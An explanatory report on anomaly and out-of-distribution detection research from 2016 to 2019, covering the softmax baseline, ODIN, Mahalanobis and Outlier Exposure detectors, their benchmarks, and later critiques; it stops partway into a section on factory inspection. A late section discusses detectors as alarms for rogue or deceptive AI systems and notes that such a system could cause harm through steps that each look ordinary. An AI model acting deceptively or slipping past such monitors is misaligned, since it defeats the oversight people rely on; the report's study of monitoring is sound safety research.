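# What outlasted anomaly detection research from before 2020: its detectors, its benchmarks and its researchers

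## What the anomaly detection programme was, and the claim about its legacy

In machine learning, anomaly detection means flagging inputs that are unlike the data a model learned from. Engineers had studied versions of this task for decades, for instance to catch abrupt changes in signals. Between 2016 and 2019, a small group of researchers took it up for deep neural networks, the layered models that by then dominated image and speech recognition, and gave AI safety as one of their reasons. They proposed detectors, built test sets and measured how well networks performed in unfamiliar conditions. This report calls that work "the programme". Because it came just before large language models took over the field, it is a useful test of a claim one of its leading members made in 2022 that machine learning methods do not last, but the datasets and the research community do.

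An experiment from the start of the period shows the fault that the group wanted to fix. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a small network to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The network misread fewer than 2% of the test digits. They then gave it images of random noise, which contain no digits, yet the probability it assigned to its top choice averaged 91%. For images of printed characters, the average was 92%. When the network misread a real digit, the average was only 86%, so it was more confident about noise than about the digits it got wrong.

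The cause lies in the last step of the calculation. For each of the ten digits the network computes a score, $z_k$, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

These probabilities must add up to one across the ten digits, so no probability is left for "none of these". The exponential also magnifies small differences between scores. If one digit scores 3 points higher than the other nine, which are all equal, its probability is 69%. If it scores 5 points higher, its probability is 94%. A meaningless image can therefore be classified as an "8" with high confidence because its score for that digit happens to be a few points above the rest.

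### Detecting a change and withstanding it

Noise in place of digits is an extreme case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. With $x$ for the input and $y$ for the correct answer, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a recent analysis of how AI might cause catastrophes, gives the definition in one line:

$$P_{\text{train}}(x, y) \neq P_{\text{deploy}}(x, y)$$

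An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. Many papers of the period therefore use the term "OOD detection" for anomaly detection.

The definition covers more than strange-looking inputs. The joint probability $P(x, y)$ is the product of $P(x)$, how common each input is, and $P(y \mid x)$, which answer goes with it, and either factor can change. A fraud filter may see the same kinds of message this year as last year while criminals have begun to use one of those kinds. An anomaly detector uses only $x$, so it would not raise an alarm, but the filter would still be wrong. A model may also handle an unfamiliar input well. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* states that a difference in distribution does not by itself establish a failure. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is therefore at best an indirect way to detect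 errors, and Hendrycks and Gimpel accordingly treated the two as separate prediction problems.

Hendrycks (2022) later summarised the programme in *Machine Learning Safety*, his doctoral thesis at the University of California, Berkeley, which called robustness and anomaly detection "dual problems". Robustness means withstanding change, and anomaly detection means detecting it. Which of the two a system needs depends on whether a correct answer still exists. A robust classifier should still label a photograph of a dog as a dog when it is taken through fog. But if the photograph shows an object that belongs to none of the classifier's categories, no label is correct, and the system should express uncertainty so that a person can step in or a cautious fallback can take over. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, 2021), a research agenda from a year earlier, makes the same division, listing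 robustness and monitoring alongside two newer headings, alignment and systemic safety.

Showing progress on either problem requires a benchmark, a fixed set of test items and a fixed score for comparing models. In 2016 deep learning had hardly any benchmarks for anomalies. Hendrycks and Gimpel improvised some from existing datasets by training a network on one dataset and using images from another as the anomalies. They listed these standard tasks and measures among their paper's contributions, alongside the simple detector it is better known for, which flags an input when the network's top probability is low. Making benchmarks was therefore part of the programme from its first paper.

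### Why this counted as safety research

The safety argument came the same year, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper set out five research problems about accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. The researchers, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wanted problems on which people could run experiments at once. In some of the five, the designer has given the system the wrong goal. In others, including distributional shift, the goal is right but the system decides badly because its training did not prepare it for the situation.

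Amodei and colleagues' running example was a robot that cleans offices. Having learned on factory floors that harsh cleaning agents work well, it might damage an office with them. If it had never seen a pet, it might try to wash one with soap. Formally, they supposed that a model is trained on one distribution, $p_0$, and used on another, $p^*$, with plenty of labelled data for the first and few or no labels for the second. They wanted the model to often perform well on $p^*$ (robustness) and to recognise when it was performing badly (detection). The thesis paired these two goals six years later.

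They worried most about failures that nobody would notice. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does poorly on noisy ones but often still assigns high confidence to its output, as some of the researchers had seen in their own work. A medical classifier might give a wrong diagnosis with such high confidence that no doctor looks at the case again. An automated agent might overload a power grid because it has wrongly inferred that a region is short of electricity. Safety checks can fail in the same way if they rely on a trained model, such as a vision system used to check whether a route is clear.

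Amodei and colleagues named anomaly detection as one of several relevant fields, rather than as the solution, and spent most of the passage on statistical alternatives. One is to assume that only the distribution of inputs changes, so that $p_0(y \mid x) = p^*(y \mid x)$. An engineer can then weight each training example by $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$ to estimate how the model will perform in its new setting. The estimate becomes highly unstable unless the two distributions are close, and nobody can check the assumption without labels from the new setting. They also pointed out that a system that detects that its predictions are unreliable must still do something. It can ask a human, but it may not be able to work out what to ask, and in an emergency there may be no time.

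Hendrycks and Gimpel cited this paper in their opening paragraph and wrote that estimating when a model is in error is "of great concern to AI Safety". They also gave a commercial reason, which was that undetected errors could hold up the adoption of machine learning in medicine. The second reason matters when judging influence, because hospitals and manufacturers would have wanted such detectors even if nobody had worried about AI safety.

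Anomaly detection received funding as safety research even before *Concrete Problems* appeared. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gave $6.5 million to 37 researchers through its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. One of them was Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University who would later write papers with Hendrycks. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*, puts his grant at $200,000 and describes its subject as "unknown unknowns", aspects of the world that a system's designers never modelled. Dietterich's example was a self-driving car that meets a kind of object it wasn't trained on. The usual training method assumes that the world contains only the kinds of object listed in training, so the car's software will classify the new object as one of those. He wanted the software to compute an anomaly score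 instead and, if the score exceeded some threshold, to slow the car down and pull over.

An early result from the project suggested that the problem would not go away by itself. Dietterich's team tested a random forest, a classifier that pools the votes of many decision trees, on objects from classes that were not in its training data. As they added training data, the forest assigned these objects to the classes it was trained on with more confidence. The team saw a similar effect in a deep network trained on small colour photographs and tested on figures from a computer game.

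The safety concerns in this setting were fairly practical. In an Oregon State University press release, Dietterich named basic mistakes, breakdowns and cyber attacks as the most realistic dangers of AI, ahead of machines that run amok. Amodei and colleagues likewise thought that one could discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligence. The argument still circulates. The 2025 survey *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* matches specific causes of distribution shift with specific safety problems and argues that methods for the one can serve the other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* still cites the 2016 paper when it distinguishes a failure of robustness from a wrong objective. But the argument could outlast the methods it inspired, so its survival is not evidence of whether the detectors lasted.

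### The claim of 2022

In 2022, the year of his thesis, Hendrycks wrote a series of posts with Thomas Woodside on how to do safety research using the ordinary methods of machine learning. The claim about what lasts comes from one of these posts. *A Bird's Eye View of the ML Field* argues that machine learning undergoes "creative destruction", periods in which a new technique sweeps away most of what came before, and calls such an event a tsunami. They wrote that language-processing techniques from before BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, had become almost entirely irrelevant. Many older computer vision techniques likewise had almost no influence after AlexNet, the neural network that won the leading image-recognition contest in 2012.

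Hendrycks and Woodside then considered someone in the late 2000s who cared about AI safety. They found it very hard to imagine this person developing a technique that would transfer to the present day, because deep learning was about to replace the models it applied to. But the person might have built a dataset that researchers would use far into the future, or drawn more people into the subject. More people working on safety in 2009 would have meant more professors working on it in 2022, who could have recruited more students. Hendrycks and Woodside concluded that "research ecosystems, safety culture, and datasets survive tsunamis".

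A plausible reason for the rule is that a detector depends on how a particular kind of model works. For example, a detector that uses the top softmax probability needs a model that chooses from a fixed list of classes. A benchmark needs only questions, correct answers and a way to score a model's answers, so researchers can often reuse it on the next generation of models.

The post offers little evidence for this, though. Its researcher of the late 2000s is invented, and Hendrycks and Woodside did not count how many datasets from that time are still in use and how many have been forgotten. Their survey of progress includes SQuAD, a question-answering dataset on which results had levelled off by 2019, so datasets can also stop being useful. Elsewhere in the post, they argued that most leading researchers of the older kind had failed to transfer their skills to deep learning. That is hard to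 reconcile with the idea that investment in people is safe, unless the community and its habits survive more than any one person's expertise does.

The thought experiment also fits the programme imperfectly. The programme's members already worked on deep networks, so the upheaval in the thought experiment had already happened. The field later moved from classifiers that learn one labelled task to very large models that learn from large amounts of text and images. Hendrycks and Woodside saw a reasonable chance that deep learning would not be replaced, in which case some methods from 2016 to 2019 could have survived too.

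Hendrycks had a stake in the theory that datasets and recruitment outlast everything else. He had built several of the benchmarks in question, and he co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that tries to bring more researchers into the field. The post itself says that on reading an expert's opinion, "one must ask how their incentives align with that belief". In his favour, he had also designed detectors, and the theory makes that work look less valuable.

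### Three questions for each case

If the claim holds for the programme, its benchmarks and researchers should have lasted and its detectors should not have. Testing this requires checking whether each detector or benchmark is still in use and each researcher is still active in AI safety, whether the programme brought about that detector, benchmark or career, and whether it would have come about anyway.

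Detectors and benchmarks can remain in use to different degrees. Academics may still use an old detector as the baseline that every new method has to beat, although no company runs it in a product. A benchmark may appear in hundreds of papers after the best models have begun to score about the same on it. A claim that the programme brought something about should rest on a traceable link, such as a shared research question, a method carried over or a grant. A common author is weak evidence of such a link. The hardest question is whether the result would have existed without the programme, because nobody can observe what would have happened. The best evidence is parallel work by people outside the group. If they were building much the same thing at the same time, the programme probably affected the date or name of the result more than its existence.

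The dates of two benchmarks show why these questions need separate answers. ImageNet-C, a test on artificially corrupted photographs by Hendrycks and Dietterich, appeared in 2019, within the period, and addressed one of the programme's two central problems. ImageNet-R, which tests whether a classifier still recognises objects in paintings, sculptures and other renditions, followed in 2020. It falls outside the period but continues the same work on robustness, and the paper that introduced it forms a section of the reliability chapter in Hendrycks's thesis.

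MMLU also dates from 2020 and has Hendrycks as its first author. It is a multiple-choice test of how much a language model knows in 57 subjects, including law, physics and medicine. It doesn't test whether a model withstands or detects a change in its data. Hendrycks's thesis has sections on robustness, anomaly detection and machine ethics, but none on MMLU. The omission proves little, because a thesis needn't include all of its author's work. Still, anyone who credits the programme with MMLU has to argue that it contributed less directly, through the experience Hendrycks had gained in building tests or the reputation his earlier papers had given him.

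## The detectors: from the softmax baseline to Outlier Exposure

If Hendrycks and Woodside were right in 2022, the detectors are the part of the programme that should have disappeared. Four of them, published between 2016 and 2018, show how the approach developed. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) uses a classifier's confidence unadjusted, while ODIN adjusts it first. The Mahalanobis detector uses the network's internal features instead, and Outlier Exposure retrains the network on sample anomalies.

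### Maximum softmax probability

The detector that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016 needs nothing beyond an ordinary trained classifier. The engineer runs an input $x$ through the network, computes the softmax probabilities $p_k(x)$ and keeps the largest:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k(x)$$

If this score falls below a chosen threshold, the system flags the input.

The digit classifier was confident about random noise, but it was usually even more confident about real digits. A detector only needs noise to score lower than real digits do, and MSP separated the two with an AUROC of 90%. The softmax probability is therefore useful for ranking inputs, even though it is a misleading measure of confidence.

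AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve shows, for every threshold, what share of normal inputs the detector accepts and what share of anomalies it wrongly accepts. The area under it equals the probability that a random normal input gets a higher score than a random anomaly, so we can compute it by counting pairs. Suppose four normal inputs have MSP scores of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and three anomalies have scores of 0.92, 0.70 and 0.50. The inputs at 0.99 and 0.95 each outscore all three anomalies, the one at 0.90 outscores two, and the one at 0.60 outscores one. The normal input scores higher in 9 of the 12 pairs, so the AUROC is 75%.

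AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a network can be far too confident about everything and still do well on it. Researchers can compute AUROC without choosing a threshold, but anyone who uses the detector must choose one. With a threshold of 0.8, the detector in the example catches two of the three anomalies and raises a false alarm on one of the four normal inputs. Catching the third anomaly would require a threshold above 0.92, which would cause false alarms on two of the four normal inputs.

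AUROC does not depend on how rare anomalies are. If 100 out of 100,000 inputs are anomalies, a detector that catches 95% of them and flags 5% of normal inputs will raise 95 correct alarms and nearly 5,000 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms will be correct. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also reported the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are anomalous, and recall is the share of anomalies that the detector flags. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, they used MSP to detect the 5% of test images that their network misclassified. The AUROC was 93%, but the AUPR for errors was only 43%, compared with 5% for random flagging.

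MSP did best when the anomalies looked very different from the training data. The AUROC was 96% for the CIFAR-10 network, with photographs of scenes and random noise as the anomalies, and 95% for a classifier of film reviews that was given product reviews. It fell to 75% when Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on 15 subjects from a collection of newsgroup posts and used the other five as anomalies. They also trained a network to label parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* articles and tested whether MSP could tell newswire from other writing. The AUROC was 80% for tweets and 61% for weblogs, which was the weakest result and not far above guessing. They noted that the weblogs were unusually close to the training data. That is a fair explanation, but a human supervisor is also most likely to miss subtle differences.

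### The 2016 paper as an evaluation recipe

The tests in that paper were easy to copy because the anomalies came from existing public datasets. For a detector trained on handwritten digits, Hendrycks and Gimpel used handwritten letters, printed characters and black-and-white photographs as anomalies. For text, they left some of a dataset's subjects out of training and used those. The paper also specified two measures to report, AUROC and AUPR, and provided MSP as a simple baseline. Hendrycks and Gimpel wrote that they hoped other researchers would surpass it. Their own second detector, based on how well an added component could reconstruct the input, did so on some of the tasks.

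Many researchers took up the invitation. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the test settings of more than 100 papers on detecting unfamiliar images. The OpenOOD benchmark project has reimplemented about 40 detectors so that researchers can compare them under the same conditions, and its leaderboard still includes MSP. The original papers on ODIN, the Mahalanobis detector and Outlier Exposure all compared their methods with MSP.

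It is less clear whether the field needed this particular paper. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried a variant of their score that measured how far the probabilities were from uniform, found that it gave much the same results, and noted its similarity to entropy measures in papers dating back to 1997. Zhang and colleagues also describe open-set recognition, a separate line of research with essentially the same goal and its own methods and benchmarks. Someone else would probably have tried softmax confidence on unfamiliar images before long. The 2016 paper's more distinctive contribution was to give later researchers a common starting point.

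The recipe had a weakness, however, because two datasets differ in more than their subjects. Their images may come from different cameras, or may have been cropped or shrunk differently. A detector could score well by using such differences without identifying an object as new.

### ODIN: adjusting the softmax score

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, kept the softmax score and tried to widen the gap between normal and anomalous images. Their detector, ODIN, also works on a network that somebody has already trained. It makes two changes, the first of which is to divide the network's raw scores $z_k$ by a number $T$, called the temperature, before applying the softmax:

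$$p_k(x;T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Setting $T = 1$ gives the ordinary softmax. In their lead example, Liang and colleagues used $T = 1000$, which makes all the probabilities nearly equal. The tiny differences that remain carry different information from the ordinary probabilities. For $K$ classes and a large $T$, the top probability is approximately

$$\frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{z_{\max} - \bar z}{T}\right)$$

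where $\bar z$ is the average of the raw scores. The ordinary softmax score depends mostly on how far the top class is ahead of its closest rivals, whereas at a high temperature what counts is how far it is above the average.

Suppose a classifier with ten classes gives one image raw scores of 10 for one class, 7 for another and 0 for the remaining eight. It gives a second image 5.2 for one class and 0 for the other nine. The ordinary softmax gives both images a top probability of about 95%, so MSP can't separate them. At $T = 1000$ the top probabilities are 10.08% and 10.05%. The difference is tiny, but a threshold between the two values would separate the images.

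ODIN's other change is to alter the image slightly. It computes how the top probability would respond to a small change in each pixel, then moves every pixel a small step $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the probability:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x \log p_{\max}(x;T)\right)$$

Adversarial attacks use the same calculation to fool the network by lowering the probability of the correct class. Liang and colleagues reversed the direction of the change because they had observed that this can raise the scores of normal images more than those of anomalies. ODIN feeds the altered image $\tilde{x}$ back into the network and compares the top probability at temperature $T$ with a threshold.

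In their lead example, Liang and colleagues trained a DenseNet network on CIFAR-10 and used cropped images from TinyImageNet, a collection of 200 other classes, as anomalies. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, MSP also accepted 34.7% of the anomalies, while ODIN accepted 4.3%. This was one of ODIN's better results. With a different network design and the same two datasets, the share of accepted anomalies fell from 38.9% to 23.4%.

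ODIN was also tuned on anomalies that a real user wouldn't have. For each set of anomalies, Liang and colleagues chose $T$ and $\varepsilon$ using 1,000 images held out from that set. They reported that the choice of tuning images appeared to be unimportant, but a detector for unforeseen inputs ought to work without any samples of them. MSP's only setting to tune is the threshold.

### Mahalanobis distance: looking inside the network

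A softmax classifier divides its inputs along boundaries between classes. An image that lies far from every boundary gets high confidence, even if it also lies far from every image in the training data. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) therefore measures distance from the training data directly. It uses the network's features, the list of numbers $f(x)$ that the network computes from an image just before it scores the classes.

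The detector first computes the average feature list $\mu_c$ of the training images in each class $c$. It also computes one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, which records how much the features vary around these averages and how they vary together. For a new image, it finds the closest class and uses the negative of the distance as the score:

$$M(x) = \max_c \; -\left(f(x)-\mu_c\right)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \left(f(x)-\mu_c\right)$$

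This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how large a deviation is compared with the usual variation. Suppose one feature typically varies by 3 units around the class average and another by 1 unit, independently of each other. An image that is 3 units off on only the first feature has a squared distance of $3^2/3^2 = 1$, which is unremarkable, while an image that is 3 units off on only the second has a squared distance of $3^2/1^2 = 9$.

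Lee and colleagues added a small change to the image, like ODIN's, and combined scores from several layers of the network. These additions account for much of the gain. They trained a ResNet network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs of house numbers, with the threshold again set to accept 95% of normal images. MSP caught 32% of the anomalies, the distance score alone 55%, ODIN 87% and the complete detector 96%. Their headline result used CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, as the normal data and photographs of scenes as the anomalies. ODIN caught 45.6% of the anomalies and the Mahalanobis detector 90.9%.

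The Mahalanobis detector's best figures, like ODIN's, came from tuning on sample anomalies. Because such samples are often unavailable, Lee and colleagues repeated the tests, tuning instead on normal images altered to fool the network. On the headline task, the share of anomalies the Mahalanobis detector caught fell from 90.9% to 56.6%, while ODIN's share fell to 31.6%. When the anomalies were images of house numbers, ODIN's share fell from 62.7% to 12.2%, below the 20.3% that MSP caught without tuning. Much of the apparent progress between 2016 and 2018 therefore depended on knowing roughly what the anomalies would look like.

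### Outlier Exposure: practising on other anomalies

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, tried to deal with that dependence. They showed the network a large and varied set of outliers during training, hoping it would learn to recognise other kinds. The Future of Life Institute, which had awarded Dietterich a grant in 2015, supported the work, so in this case the link between safety funding and a detector is documented.

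The method can improve several kinds of detector. When Hendrycks and colleagues combined it with MSP, they kept the 2016 score and changed the network that produces it. They took a trained classifier $f$ and continued its training with an extra term:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\left[-\log f_y(x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log f_k(x')\right]$$

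The left-hand term is the ordinary training loss, which is small when the network assigns a high probability to a normal image's correct class $y$. The right-hand term applies to the outliers $x'$ and is smallest when the network spreads its probability evenly over all $K$ classes. With ten classes, an even spread gives a value of 2.3, while putting 91% on one class and 1% on each of the others gives about 4.2. Training therefore discourages confident answers on outliers. The right-hand term's weight, $\lambda$, was 0.5 in the image experiments.

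For the CIFAR-10 network, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered from the web. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the images that also appear in CIFAR and tested on separate datasets. On average across these, Outlier Exposure raised the AUROC from 89.3% to 97.8%. With the threshold set to catch 95% of anomalies, the share of normal images wrongly flagged fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. (ODIN's measure is the reverse, the share of anomalies missed, so the figures aren't comparable.) Outlier Exposure also helped with text, raising the AUROC for a classifier of film reviews from 61.6% to 89.3%.

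The tests of Outlier Exposure, unlike those of ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector, involved no tuning on each set of test anomalies. Training a house-number classifier with photographs of natural scenes as outliers even made it better at detecting emojis. The outliers had to be varied, though. Images with added noise didn't work, because the network soon memorised the noise pattern. A CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when its only outliers were the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The number of outliers mattered less, and 50,000 images did almost as well as the larger sets.

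### Whether the later detectors were progress

Each of these papers, and many later ones, reported large gains over MSP. Two 2023 studies tested whether the gains hold under stricter conditions.

Zhang and colleagues, the OpenOOD team, found that papers used such different combinations of datasets that readers could hardly compare their results. They also criticised tuning a detector on the anomalies used to test it, which they said "goes against basic machine learning principles". They excluded shrunken versions of two popular image collections from their own tests because resizing had left obvious artifacts that made the anomalies trivial to detect. Liang and colleagues had used both resized sets in their ODIN experiments, although their lead example used cropped images.

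Under these conditions no detector won on every dataset, but some still did better than MSP. ASH, a newer method that modifies the network's internal activations, topped the OpenOOD leaderboard for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. On anomalies that resemble the normal images, ASH had an AUROC of about 82%, compared with 77% for MSP on the same network. On anomalies that are easier to tell apart, the figures were 96% and 87%. Nearly all methods did much worse when they also had to accept familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions, such as corrupted photographs or drawings.

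In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) investigated what the newer detectors respond to. They distinguished semantic shift, which brings in objects from new classes, from covariate shift, which changes how familiar objects look. Most test sets mix the two, but Yang and colleagues built one that contains almost only semantic shift. They chose new classes from the larger collection that ImageNet comes from, so that all the images have a similar origin. They removed categories that overlapped with the normal ones and spent 20 hours picking out classes that people could tell apart by eye. Violas, for instance, look too much like violins. The test set has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

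They then tested how well nine detectors, run on 13 image classifiers, could find images of new classes and how well they could find failures. Failures include all images of new classes as well as ordinary ImageNet photographs that the classifier gets wrong. The table gives the average AUROC, in per cent, for six of the detectors. OpenImage-O is an earlier test set whose images come from a different source. Max-Logit uses the network's highest raw score, Max-Cosine is another method based on the raw scores, and ViM combines raw scores with internal features.

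| Detector | New classes, OpenImage-O | New classes, ImageNet-OOD | Failures, ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 86.9 |
| Max-Logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 84.1 |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 | 84.8 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 82.5 |
| ASH | 90.1 | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 65.9 |

ASH beats MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but is slightly behind it on ImageNet-OOD, where no detector leads MSP by as much as one point. MSP is the best of the nine detectors at detecting failures. Yang and colleagues noted that earlier studies had also found that no modern detector surpasses MSP at this.

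This seems to be because newer detectors react strongly to appearance. When Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the classifier still recognised it with 98% confidence. But ViM, which had rated the original more familiar than 99% of the images of new classes, rated the zoomed version more familiar than only 62% of them. The researchers also tried the detectors on networks with random weights. Such networks have learned nothing about which inputs are familiar, so every AUROC should be about 50%. Yet the detectors tended to rate blurred photographs as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar.

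Even Max-Logit's small lead on new classes had little value. Yang and colleagues found that it ranks images of new classes about as MSP does, but gives higher scores to normal photographs that the classifier gets wrong. This raises the AUROC for new classes, since those photographs count as normal, but it makes the classifier's mistakes harder to catch.

These results cover detectors that work on an already trained network. Yang and colleagues didn't test Outlier Exposure or the full 2018 Mahalanobis method, since their version used only one layer of features. ASH's lead on the OpenOOD leaderboard shows that some later methods help on some anomalies. But seven years of work on these detectors had produced nothing better than the baseline for catching a classifier's errors, which was half of what Hendrycks and Gimpel set out to do.

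### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scoring rules can't fix the problem. A classifier learns only what it needs to tell its own classes apart. A detector based on the classifier's confidence measures whether the classifier is unsure which known label to assign, and a detector based on its features measures whether those features are unusual. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different source.

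To show the difference, Li and colleagues trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. They then tested it on photographs of dogs. Its training had not required it to learn what distinguishes dogs from cats, and its features for the two overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537 on the dogs, barely better than guessing. Confidence can fail in the same way. A small network they trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks, with the same confidence as for real trucks.

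Three classes make an extreme case, so Li and colleagues ran a larger experiment on networks trained on ImageNet. For each network, they trained a simple linear classifier, called the Oracle, to separate the features of normal images from those of anomalies. The Oracle is trained on labelled examples of the anomalies, which no real detector would have. If even the Oracle cannot separate some anomalies from normal images, they reasoned, the features lack the information needed to do so, and no scoring rule can recover it. On the harder datasets, including ImageNet-OOD, the Oracle did not separate the two cleanly.

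Li and colleagues also found a problem when the features did contain the information needed to detect anomalies. The Mahalanobis detector uses all the features, although only some of them help to distinguish a given kind of anomaly. When they used the anomalies themselves to select the most useful directions, the AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped with one set of anomalies made the detector worse on others, so an engineer can't make the selection without knowing what anomalies to expect.

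The Oracle is weaker evidence than Li and colleagues' term for its mistakes, "irreducible error", suggests. It draws only straight boundaries through the feature space, so a more flexible classifier might separate images that it confuses. Li and colleagues themselves call it a proxy for the best possible performance. The limit also depends on one network's features, and a network trained differently might have learned more useful ones. Still, whatever the exact size of the error, if a network represents dogs as cats, a detector that uses only that representation will take them for cats.

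Detectors based on confidence also tend to flag some normal images, even though they contain nothing new. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label could be right and the network has good reason to be unsure. Li and colleagues found that confidence scores separated such photographs from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 60%.

Li and colleagues also examined the obvious remedies, such as adding a class for "anything else" and training it on sample anomalies. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, in the extra class, but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

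Another remedy is to drop the classifier and train a model of how probable each input is. Hendrycks and colleagues had already found in 2018 that such a model, trained on CIFAR-10, assigned higher probability to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Li and colleagues explain why a better model needn't help. Suppose half the normal data are dogs, divided equally among 1,000 breeds, and half are cats, divided equally among 10 breeds. An accurate model will give each dog breed a hundredth of the probability of each cat breed. A detector based on that probability would then score every dog as far more anomalous than any cat, although both are normal.

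In their tests, Outlier Exposure improved detection for most of the datasets with new classes. But it also lowered the network's accuracy on normal images, and accuracy on familiar objects with a changed appearance fell by more than 10%. Hendrycks and colleagues had set $\lambda$ to keep the effect on accuracy negligible, but they were concerned with ordinary test images. The two groups used different outliers and training procedures, so the original method may not lose the same amount of accuracy. Still, a conflict between the programme's two goals, detection and robustness, is plausible, because training a network to be unsure about anything unusual can make it less sure about a known object in unusual conditions.

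Li and colleagues conclude that designers should first decide which of the two they want. A hospital that receives scans from a new machine may be better off with a classifier that still works than with one that flags every scan. MSP still has some use, since its AUROC of about 80% on ImageNet-OOD is well above guessing, and doubt about the label is relevant to someone who wants to catch errors. The criticism applies most strongly to the claim that a detector can recognise whatever its designers failed to anticipate, the ability that had made anomaly detection attractive for safety.

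### The effect of pretraining

Larger models improved detection more reliably than new scoring rules did. Li and colleagues credit a 2021 paper by Stanislav Fort, Jie Ren and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, and work by several later groups, with showing that detection improves when models are bigger and pretrained on large, varied datasets. During such pretraining, a network learns many distinctions that its final task doesn't require, perhaps including the one between dogs and cats. In Li and colleagues' tests, with thresholds set to accept 95% of normal images, MSP missed 77% of ImageNet-OOD anomalies on a standard ResNet and 56% on a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data. The Oracle's error was above 5% even for the very large model.

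Some of the gain may come from models having seen the anomalous classes during pretraining. The MSP scores of certain models jumped on ImageNet-OOD while their ordinary accuracy barely changed. Li and colleagues traced this to pretraining on the larger ImageNet collection, from which the test's "new" classes come. Any real improvement owes little to research on detectors, because the models improved for other reasons and the 2016 score improved as a result.

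## Where anomaly detectors are used today

In 2022, Hendrycks and Woodside argued that methods do not last, but they still had high hopes for anomaly detection. *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, another post in their series, lists research that might reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. The post calls anomaly detection "an indispensable tool". Hendrycks and Woodside suggested that detectors could recognise rogue AI systems well before those systems caused serious damage, provide automatic alarms for AI systems that nobody yet considers safe, and continually scan hospitals for new pathogens.

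Hendrycks had been more guarded in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* a year earlier. In a comment for the Alignment Newsletter, which summarises AI safety research, he explained that he and his co-authors had kept existential risk mostly implicit to avoid alienating readers. He said he would have enjoyed discussing how anomaly detection could help against deceptive AI systems and engineered microorganisms.

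In their 2022 post, Hendrycks and Woodside gave anomaly detection the top rating of three dots for importance but only two for tractability. They described image anomalies as one of the hardest problems in image understanding. They thought progress was even slower than on adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to fool a model), perhaps because fewer people worked on anomalies. They also listed the objections that a detector is no help if it identifies a rogue system only once nobody can stop it, and that detecting a dangerous system does not make it less dangerous.

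The detectors of 2016 to 2018 fell far short of such a watchdog. They assessed single images or short texts, but a rogue system might do harm through a series of steps that each look ordinary. Most unusual behaviour is harmless, so a watchdog that responded only to novelty would also raise many false alarms.

More modest uses would still count against the claim that the detectors did not last. A system in use today might run one of the programme's algorithms or apply the same idea through a new one. A system that shares only the goal of noticing something unusual is weak evidence of the programme's influence.

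### Factory inspection

Factory inspection is an unusually clear case of the anomaly detection problem. Images of normal products are plentiful, but defects are rare, varied and often unavailable when engineers design the system (Ferrari, Osmani and Lamma, 2026, *Mahalanobis PatchCore*). The detector therefore has to learn from images of normal products alone.

MSP is useless here because "good product" is the only class, so the softmax gives it a probability of 100% for every image. ODIN and the form of Outlier Exposure that builds on MSP fail for the same reason. Of the programme's four detectors, only the Mahalanobis detector, which measures distance from the training data, is easy to apply here.

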